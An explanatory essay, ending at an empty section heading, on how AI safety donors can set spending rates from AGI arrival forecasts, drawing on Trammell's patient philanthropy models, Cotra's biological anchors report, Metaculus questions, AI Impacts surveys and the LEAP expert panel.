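# Calibrating philanthropic spending models for AI safety to published AI timelines

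## Why a spending model needs a forecast of when AGI arrives

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Private donors pay for much of it, and the largest of them hold far more money than they give away in any one year, so they have to decide how fast to spend as well as what to fund. A donor can spend money this year to train researchers and start projects, or invest it and have more to give later. The *spending rate* is the share of remaining capital that a funder spends in a year, and a *spending schedule* gives that rate for every year.

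The spending schedule depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because the money may no longer be useful afterward. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. Safety research funded after a company has built AGI comes too late to change how the company built it. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, adds that a very good outcome could have the same effect on a fund as a very bad one, because a charitable endowment would have few uses left if AGI made everyone rich.

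### A donor with $100 million

Suppose a donor has $100 million, earns 5% a year after inflation on the unspent balance, and cares only about work done before AGI. Spending only the interest, $5 million a year, would preserve the fund indefinitely. But if AGI arrives in ten years, the donor will have paid for $50 million of work and will still have $100 million that can no longer buy anything useful. A donor who knew the date in advance could have emptied the fund by spending $12.95 million at the end of each of the ten years. If the known date were thirty years away, the annual amount would be about $6.5 million.

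Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the donor has to weigh four things against one another. One is investment returns, which are a reason to wait because $100 million invested at 5% a year grows to $163 million in ten years and $265 million in twenty.

The chance that AGI arrives before the money is spent is a reason to spend sooner. At a 5% return, a dollar held for a year grows to $1.05, but it is useful only if AGI has not arrived by then. If the chance of arrival that year is 2%, the held dollar is worth $1.03 on average, so waiting is better than spending now. If the chance is 10%, it is worth only 94.5 cents. Waiting and spending now are equally good when the chance is about 4.8%.

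Spending has *diminishing returns*: each further dollar in a given year achieves less than the one before. A funder with a hundred times the budget cannot find a hundred times as many good researchers, and some projects cannot start until others finish. The models express this with a returns exponent, η, where output grows as spending to the power η. If η = 0.5, quadrupling a year's budget only doubles what it achieves. Spending $100 million in a single year then yields 10 units of output, while spending $10 million in each of ten years yields almost 32, before counting any interest. Diminishing returns therefore make it unwise to save everything or to spend everything at once. Without them, a donor facing a constant chance below 4.8% would save everything, and a donor facing a higher one would spend everything at once. With them, the 4.8% threshold determines whether yearly spending should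 rise or fall over time.

Lastly, something other than AGI may cause the plan to fail. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which success counts for less, here mainly because some other catastrophe may come first. At 2% a year, success ten years from now counts for about 82% of success today. Dickens collected estimates for several parts of this rate. Estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.0013% to 0.26% a year, depending on the source. The chance that a long-lived institution loses its money or its purpose was about 0.5%, a figure based on one researcher's cursory look at old foundations. Outright seizure by a government added at most 0.1%. These figures are guesses, as Dickens acknowledges. A model with its own AGI forecast has to leave AGI out of the discount rate to avoid counting the same risk twice.

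### Arrival distribution, survival probability and hazard

For this kind of calculation, the donor needs an *arrival distribution*, not just a single date. The distribution assigns a probability to each year in which AGI could arrive. The donor can use it to calculate the *survival probability*, which is the probability that AGI has not arrived by a given year, and the *hazard*, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

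Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years and puts the remaining 50% on it arriving later or never.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Survival probability at year's end | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 75% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 5% | 70% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 5% | 65% | 7.1% |
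| 8 | 5% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 5% | 55% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 9.1% |

Suppose that, at the outset, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years. The hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, starts at 5%. It rises because each year without AGI rules out one possible arrival year. By the start of year 10, there is a 55% chance that AGI has not yet arrived, so the hazard that year is 5 divided by 55, or about 9.1%. A constant hazard of 6.7% would also produce a 50% chance over the ten years, but with more of the risk early and less late. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the median year and still give a donor different reasons to spend quickly.

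If the donor with $100 million holds the whole fund for ten years, there is a 50% chance of having $163 million and a 50% chance of having nothing of use, for an average of $81 million. The hazard is above 4.8% in every row, though only just in the first. On this forecast, the amount spent each year should shrink over the decade, slowly at first.

### Patient philanthropy and the figure of 1%

The best-developed work on the timing of giving did not at first use a probability distribution over AGI arrival dates. Its main author is Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. It focuses on patient philanthropists, donors who do not value a benefit less merely because it comes later. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that, on standard assumptions, such donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

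Trammell set out the informal case for waiting to give in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*). Interest rates are high partly because most people are impatient, so anyone willing to wait earns a premium. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century. Later donors will also know more about what works, and may live at a time when money can do more. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the present is probably not the most influential time in history, so the case for investing remains strong. He grants that if the present were the most influential time, donors would have a powerful reason to spend now.

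The best time to spend also depends on other donors. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied funders of the same cause who differ in patience and found that, in the simplest settings, the more patient ones spend nothing early on and leave that period to the others. The AI spending models mostly assume a single funder, or a group that acts as one.

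Even a patient single funder should usually spend something. Trammell's rule of thumb is that if impact grows with the logarithm of spending, and the present is a typical time, the best spending rate equals the discount rate. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction, seizure and loss of purpose at 1% in total should spend 1% a year. The rule is a special case of a result that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and which Dickens uses as well. Written with the returns exponent η, an investment return *r* and a discount rate δ, it reads:

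spending rate = (δ − ηr) / (1 − η)

As η approaches zero, the logarithmic case, the right-hand side approaches δ. When returns diminish less sharply, the result can be lower. At δ = 1%, *r* = 5% and η = 0.2, the formula gives zero, meaning it is always better to wait another year. Adding a constant AGI hazard of 7% a year, roughly what a 50% chance of AGI within ten years implies, raises δ to 8%. The formula then gives 8% in the logarithmic case and 8.75% with η = 0.2.

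A model without an arrival date favours slow spending mostly because its horizon has no end, its discount rate is small, and the fund compounds faster than the risks erode it. The equations include no date, such as 2035 or 2045, when the money becomes worthless.

A modeller can try to fix this by adding the yearly chance of AGI to the discount rate as another constant, as Dickens did in 2020. At the time, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, which Dickens correctly converted to 2.97% a year. His conversions of expert surveys look too low. For a 2013 survey with a median of 2050, he gives 1.11% a year, but that implies only about a 34% chance of AGI over the 37 years. A 50% chance requires 1.9% a year. The more basic problem is that a constant cannot represent a forecast in which the danger is low for some years and then rises.

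Trammell himself made an exception for AI. In the interview, he agreed that anyone who expects transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution) within about a decade has a fleeting opportunity to spend and should take it. For later dates, he thought the choice between spending and saving was ambiguous, since AI might also raise the return on savings or open better uses for them.

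People often use a figure of just over 1% a year to represent this whole school. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 spending model by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, contrasts its results with earlier estimates of that size. It cites Todd 2021 and MacAskill 2022 for those estimates, but neither source recommends 1%.

Benjamin Todd's number, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), is an estimate of what donors were actually giving. He put giving by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, at about $420 million a year out of some $46 billion, which works out to about 0.9%. Todd took the figure as an argument for giving faster. He wrote that even fairly patient donors favoured more than 1%, and that the median answer at a 2020 gathering of the movement's leaders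 was 3%. The $46 billion included $16.5 billion held by the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, the same giving comes to 1.4%. Trammell's rough estimate in the 2020 interview had been 5%, so people close to these funds disagreed widely about the current rate, let alone the right one.

MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, suggests that the spending rate should perhaps be in the low single digits for a patient donor, and higher for someone who thinks transformative AI will probably come within our lifetimes. A footnote gives two results from a simple model of Trammell's: 2.4% a year at a moderately influential time, and 0.83% if influence stays level for fifty years and then falls permanently to a tenth of its present level. MacAskill warns readers not to rely on either. The 1% is best read as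 a rough description of what donors did around 2020, and it happens to lie near the low end of what patient models produce.

### The few models that start from an AI forecast

The idea that AI timelines should affect when safety work is done is older than the spending models. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour argued that work done long before a threat may turn out to be aimed at the wrong problem, whereas training people and building a movement do more good the earlier they start. Ord used no equations but suggested that quantitative models might bring big gains.

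Few published models take an AI timeline as an input and return a spending schedule, and individual researchers have written them as online essays with code attached rather than as journal articles. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, found a direct relationship between the expected date of AGI and the best rate of spending on safety research. Cook and Corlouer published a much more detailed model a year later.

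*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* has the simplest mechanism, in which a donor wants to give an equal amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant. A donor certain that this will happen in five years would give 20% of starting wealth a year, and one certain that it will take ten years would give 10%. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely assigns half the budget to each plan, and so gives 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution whose median is seven years, the donor gives about 20% at first and less each year after. The model ignores investment returns. This matters little if returns are 5% a year, but a great deal if funds that bet on AI earn 50% or more, as one commenter expects.

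All of these models treat AGI as the end of useful spending, but some researchers disagree. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a case for spending most philanthropic money during the period of very rapid AI progress, after investments have grown perhaps tenfold or a hundredfold. A donor who accepts this still needs a forecast to decide when to stop saving.

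A modeller can choose from three kinds of published forecast. The biological-anchors report estimates when training transformative AI will become affordable, by comparing the computing power it might need with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. Metaculus combines its users' predictions on questions with written criteria for what counts as AGI. In surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely machines are to match human performance by various dates, or the year in which they expect it. Each kind has its own definition of the event, so a median year from one cannot simply replace a median year from another.

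## What the biological-anchors report supplies

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), released the biological-anchors report in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that many of the numbers were still changing and that the conclusions did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

The foundation wanted an estimate of when transformative AI would arrive so that it could plan its spending. Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that it held about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra said that Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, had relied on conversations with technical advisers in 2016 when he put the chance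 of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. She said that by early 2019 the staff were planning a large expansion in giving and wanted a firmer estimate before deciding which causes to fund.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI is demanding. She turns the comparison with the industrial revolution into a growth rate. AI counts as transformative if it makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it did in 2020, doubling every two or three years instead of every 25 to 30.

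### How much computation training would take

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and projected that a machine that powerful would cost about $1,000 by around 2020. Cotra thinks Moravec was about right on the hardware, but a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right program, and evolution took a great many lifetimes to find one. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed adding the cost of that search. In current AI the search is training, in which a computer adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model (its parameters) until the model does well on a large set of examples. In his summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky frames the question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when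 somebody could afford it.

Cotra measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. She used her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a central value of 10^15. She guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times the central value, because engineered devices such as cameras still seemed somewhat worse than their natural counterparts.

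It is harder to estimate how long such a model has to train, and for this Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest is a human childhood. Twenty years at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $6 million at the report's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Companies could already afford that, and a child learns faster than a machine, so Cotra multiplied the figure by a penalty of a thousand or more. The highest anchor is all the computation that animal brains performed during the evolution of the human brain, most of it in nematodes.

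Cotra put most of the weight between these extremes. The middle anchors start with a model of roughly brain size and use *scaling laws*, observed regularities in how much data larger models need. In 2020 these suggested that doubling a model's size required about 1.7 times as many training examples. The computation per example depends on how long the model must run before it gets feedback, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got feedback after every word. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, got it after a whole game, and cost about as much to train although it was 3,000 times smaller. If a model has to finish an eight-hour task before it can learn from the result, each example takes 28,800 times as much computation as a one-second example. Nobody knew which horizon transformative AI would require, so the middle anchors cover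 horizons from seconds to years.

The result is a probability distribution over the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, spanning about 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra spread 90% of the weight across the anchors. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

### From computation to a year

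Cotra used three trends to turn this into dates. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would steadily cut the computation needed, at a rate equivalent to about 30% more effective computation a year. She expected the largest training budget to climb within a few years from under $10 million to between $1 billion and $10 billion, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of GDP.

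For example, a budget of $1 billion in 2025 would grow to about $180 billion by 2040, when each dollar would buy 256 times as much computation as in 2020. That would pay for about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Twenty years of algorithmic progress would make this computation about 190 times as effective, equivalent to 9 × 10^32 FLOP in 2020. The probability that somebody can afford to train transformative AI by 2040 is the share of the distribution at or below that number. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a rising curve, and the increase from one year to the next is the probability that training first becomes affordable in the later year.

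On these trends, effective computation grows about 2.4-fold a year in the 2030s. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by only 2.6 years, and an uncertainty of 20 orders of magnitude translates into decades. Errors in the trends matter more because they compound. Yet Cotra gave only the requirement a full distribution. For the trends she used a best guess, with an aggressive and a conservative variant, and told Wiblin that the proper approach would have been to model their uncertainty too.

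The curve differs from an arrival distribution in two ways. It gives the year in which training becomes affordable, but a company may then need some years to build the model. It also leaves out events, such as war or regulation, that could halt AI research.

### The percentiles of 2020 and 2022

Epoch AI puts the report's median at 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and the 90% point after 2100. Cotra has rounded the median differently on different occasions. She told Wiblin it was 2055 but moved between 2050 and 2060 depending on the day, and in 2022 she gave her earlier median as about 2050. These differences are too small to matter for a spending model. Her caution that the method is more reliable for the median than for either tail matters more, because a donor's spending over the next few years depends heavily on the early tail.

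In August 2022 Cotra published much earlier dates.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 report | Cotra's 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | not stated | 50% |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% |
| 2100 | 78% | not stated |

The 2022 column gives Cotra's personal judgement rather than the result of a new model run. She changed her estimate mainly because she lowered the threshold to AI that could automate most AI research, which she thought would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Such AI might also need only short training horizons, since code gives quick feedback. She also expected success to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for, and saw that deep learning had not stalled. Her original figure for computation per dollar in 2020 had also been almost ten times too low.

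The forecasts in the two columns differ in shape as well as date. The 2020 figures imply an average hazard of about 1% a year up to 2036 and 3.3% from then to 2050. The 2022 figures imply about 4.4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6.4% from 2036 to 2040, and only 2.2% in the 2040s. Readers objected to the sudden drop. Cotra replied that a boom in training budgets raises the yearly probability while it lasts, and that nobody can keep multiplying budgets once they reach tens of billions of dollars. One reader accepted this but pointed out that placing the drop right at 2040 requires great confidence about when the boom ends. Fitting a smooth curve to the percentiles would remove the drop, which Cotra partly intended.

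### The critics and the record

Many early objections were to the anchors. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in 2020, objected mainly to the "ecumenical" way it combined them, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022). A weighted mixture keeps the full spread of every anchor, while treating them as several imprecise measurements of one quantity would give a narrower forecast. Other sceptics said that the computation needed with 2020 algorithms might be astronomically large, with no reason for it to fall near any biological quantity. Cotra would not give that more than even odds, because she did not trust anyone's intuition, even that of AI experts, about what 15 more orders of magnitude of computation could not do. She conceded to Wiblin that this computation requirement was the most important part of the model and the least defensible, and described her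 job as building a framework for others to use with their own numbers. Karnofsky was also modest in defending the method, arguing in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it gives limits rather than a date.

Critics who expected AI sooner have been more accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the report's conclusion depended mostly on continued progress in hardware, and added in passing that Cotra had done little research on algorithms. Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), re-ran the model with different inputs and got a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025.

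The fullest retrospective is Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions of such models with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra came close on budgets and hardware prices but did not account for training runs getting longer. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, when they improved about threefold. This accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

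Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system. That amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later work suggested a shorter one instead, because gains were faster at the frontier than on old, easy tasks. Even the unadjusted rate of improvement, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been much too low. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

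Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model originally gave a date of 2043. Using Epoch's numbers, Crox got 2030 from it. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, though this is weak confirmation, since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends. The rate of growth is now on record, but the compute required for a transformative model won't be known until someone trains one.

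Alexander also thinks that recent AI has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the spacing of feedback in training, with the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A model that learns mostly from very short examples may still manage long tasks. In a public question session in early 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose own median was about 2032, asked Cotra to suppose that transformative AI had arrived in 2025 and explain what she had got wrong. She answered that horizons of about one token, a fragment of a word, would probably have turned out to be enough, in a model of around ten trillion parameters. In her 2022 update, she gave explicit weight to something close to this.

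Cotra has since moved further, to a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. These dates are for a weaker milestone than the one in the 2020 report, so they are not strictly comparable, but the original model gave only about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032. Someone who keeps to the stricter 2020 definition, with the world economy growing at 20 to 30% a year, can still defend a median in the 2040s. Much of the usual verdict that the report's forecast was twenty years too late therefore depends on which milestone is used.

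### Did the forecast set anyone's spending?

Open Philanthropy studied the timing of giving in its "last dollar" project. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation spends is its least valuable one, so each year it should fund everything that would do more good than that dollar and keep the rest. The global health staff were building a variant of Trammell's model, which had constant rates of growth and decay and recommended giving away a constant share of the money every year. Cotra, who worked on the existential risk side of the foundation, told Wiblin that her side was not building much of a model of how to allocate money over time.

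The foundation did have an estimate of the value of its last dollar. Cotra looked for a project that could absorb billions, and chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Having a mature defence a year earlier would remove some fraction of one year's risk. She estimated the cost at about $200 trillion per world saved, so $1 billion would buy a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Cotra meant this as a conservative floor, and it did not change near-term spending because the foundation was already short of projects worth funding. In early 2021 she was working on a similar estimate for AI.

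Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI safety to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. She thought that before then nobody would know enough about what the systems will look like, and that afterward other funders would move in. That window is 2042 to 2047 if the median is 2052, and 2030 to 2035 if it is 2040. On her latest dates, the window has already opened.

Whether the long timelines held back funding is disputed. Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), claims that they were "in control of funding" and names Cotra's report as the prime example. Cotra said in 2021 that a median of 2032 instead of 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. But when she moved her median to 2040 a year and a half later, she wrote that the change should in theory send more money to AI but in practice would not, because the foundation already wanted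 to spend more than it could find and evaluate grants for. She expected a larger effect on how urgently she tried to recruit people. This suggests that timelines influenced the foundation's general sense of urgency, rather than that it calculated its budget from a forecast. According to a Longterm Wiki summary, when Open Philanthropy reset its funding bar in 2023, it ranked its past grants and estimated what spending it could sustain for 20 to 50 years. The summary does not mention an AGI forecast.

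No published spending model appears to have used Cotra's distribution directly. Cook and Corlouer cite her work as motivation but run their model with round medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The 2040 median matches the one she gave in 2022, and the 2050 median is close to the one she gave in 2020, but they don't use her percentiles to set the shape of either distribution.

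## What Metaculus and researcher surveys supply

Metaculus gives a donor a full probability distribution over AI arrival dates that is not built on a model of computing power. On questions about dates, each user enters a distribution instead of a single year.

The site combines these distributions into a community forecast by averaging each user's latest entry, with more weight on recent entries. The *n*th-oldest entry gets a weight proportional to e^√n. About 1,900 people have forecast the main AGI question, so the newest 60 entries carry roughly half of the total weight. The community forecast can therefore react quickly to news, but it depends heavily on the few dozen users who updated last.

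Metaculus averages its users' whole distributions, so a confident minority still shows in the tails of the community forecast. If users with a tenth of the weight are sure that AGI will arrive next year, the forecast gives next year a 10% chance even when everyone else rules it out. A donor setting next year's budget would want to know about that minority, but the median of everyone's answers would hide it.

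### The two AGI questions

People usually quote Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to unmask it. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car (the criteria specify a 1:8 scale Ferrari) from instructions written for people. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The system must be integrated enough that it could, for example, describe its progress while building the car, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't count.

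A companion question about the first "weakly general" system does not require a robot. It uses an easier Turing test, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest. The system must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

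In late October 2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, so the harder conditions add about three years. The 25% date for the weak question was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date can still be correct because, under the Metaculus criteria, the official date is the day somebody first describes the system in public, even if judges accept it much later. Forecasters may think there is a fair chance that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has yet tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of the early probability may also come from users who have not updated their forecasts.

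80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the definition of the general system too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI might do remote office jobs or help with scientific research well before it meets the robot condition. It also calls the definition too lenient because it includes no test of long projects or new scientific ideas. For a donor, the first fault means that a company could build the AI that safety research was meant to influence years before any robot finishes a model car. The second means that a system could pass all four tests and still leave plenty of time for useful work.

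Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest that this event would speed up the economy much less than the one in the biological-anchors report. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in about ten years, whereas Cotra's transformative AI would double it in two or three. Only 35 people answered, so this is weak evidence, but even the upper quartile of 11.6% is well below her threshold.

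### How the Metaculus dates have moved

On 6 October 2022, forecasters gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. Four years later, those dates were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. The middle half of the distribution shrank from 42 years to eight and a half because the 75% date moved 36 years earlier, while the 25% date moved only two.

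A two-year change in the early quartile is still large for someone deciding what to spend now. The 25% date was more than seven years away in October 2022 but 17 months away in October 2026, partly because four years had passed.

The forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. In February 2025, the Metaculus quartiles were October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038. A year later, 80,000 Hours recorded a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both about two years later than the year before. By October 2026 the median had returned to 2030, but it was still seven months later than in February 2025, even though AI had improved rapidly at mathematics and programming in between. The robot condition is a likely reason, since progress on mathematics benchmarks does not help an AI assemble a car. Turnover among the few dozen most recent forecasters could also move the median by a year or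 two.

80,000 Hours also puts the median Metaculus forecast in 2020 at 50 years away. That differs from the 2043 date Dickens took from Metaculus the same year, presumably from a different question. A donor who copies a "Metaculus date" from an older essay should check which question it came from.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish AI research. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it widened the sample to six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents.

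AI Impacts asked survey respondents about AGI in two ways. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about full automation of labor, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

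| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out. The wider sample in 2023 may account for some of the change, though AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions each time.

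At the early end of the distribution, however, respondents in 2016 gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2025, nine years ahead. In 2023, the 10% date was 2027, only four years ahead. For all occupations, the 10% date was 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2023 survey. A donor who compared only the calendar years would see slightly later dates and miss that the wait on the tasks question had more than halved.

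The usual complaint about these surveys is their low response rates. If people who expect AGI soon are keener to answer, the dates will be too early. AI Impacts checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which helps but cannot rule out that, within a group, those who answered held different views from those who didn't. The larger worry is how much AI researchers disagree, despite their expertise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, found that respondents from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74.

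### Why all tasks and all occupations gave different dates

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to defend as a forecast. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date for full automation to the additional need for economic deployment. This contradicts the survey's wording, in which AI Impacts told respondents to leave adoption out. Some may have considered it anyway, as people easily do when they imagine a whole profession disappearing.

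The order of the questions may also explain the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of short, well-defined exercises. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice that the answers conflicted.

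The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others how likely the event was within fixed periods such as 10 or 20 years. Answers for the fixed periods implied later dates on average.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the further choices involved in turning such answers into an arrival distribution. The analyst fits a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, then has to combine thousands of curves into one. AI Impacts averaged them, which preserves the views of a confident minority, as Metaculus does. Suppose a fifth of researchers are certain that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the rest think it impossible before 2060. The average then gives a 20% chance by 2035, while the median researcher gives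 zero.

Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving the two questions equal weight. In the merged answers, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the same survey's headline figure is a 50% chance by 2047. Both fairly summarize the researchers' answers, but a donor would draw opposite lessons from them. Equal weighting is reasonable when we don't know which question people understood better, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction between the two sets of answers.

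AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer edition of the survey, from December 2024, and has "sooner than we thought" in its title. The results came out only in 2026, when the answers were more than a year old. The 2023 edition is still the usual reference, and the April 2026 review of forecasting methods treats it as the latest large survey. Anyone who uses the 2023 edition to plan spending now is relying on opinions from October 2023.

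### The LEAP panel

A more recent expert forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It also has about 60 superforecasters (people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate) and some 1,400 members of the public.

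The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The institute asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in which year they would agree if they did.

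The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

News reports and summaries tend to quote 2050 without the condition. A donor has to account for it, because there is a one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

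The LEAP panel's median is surprisingly late. It is three years later than the 2023 AI Impacts survey's, even before the 80% adjustment, although LEAP asked about an easier event and its panelists had seen two and a half more years of progress. LEAP's question excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as people, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. Part of the difference is probably due to LEAP's inclusion of economists and policy specialists. The requirement that a majority agree AGI exists may also add some delay. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of experts can affect the date as much as several years of news about AI.

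LEAP panelists have revised their views only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer.

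### The early extreme

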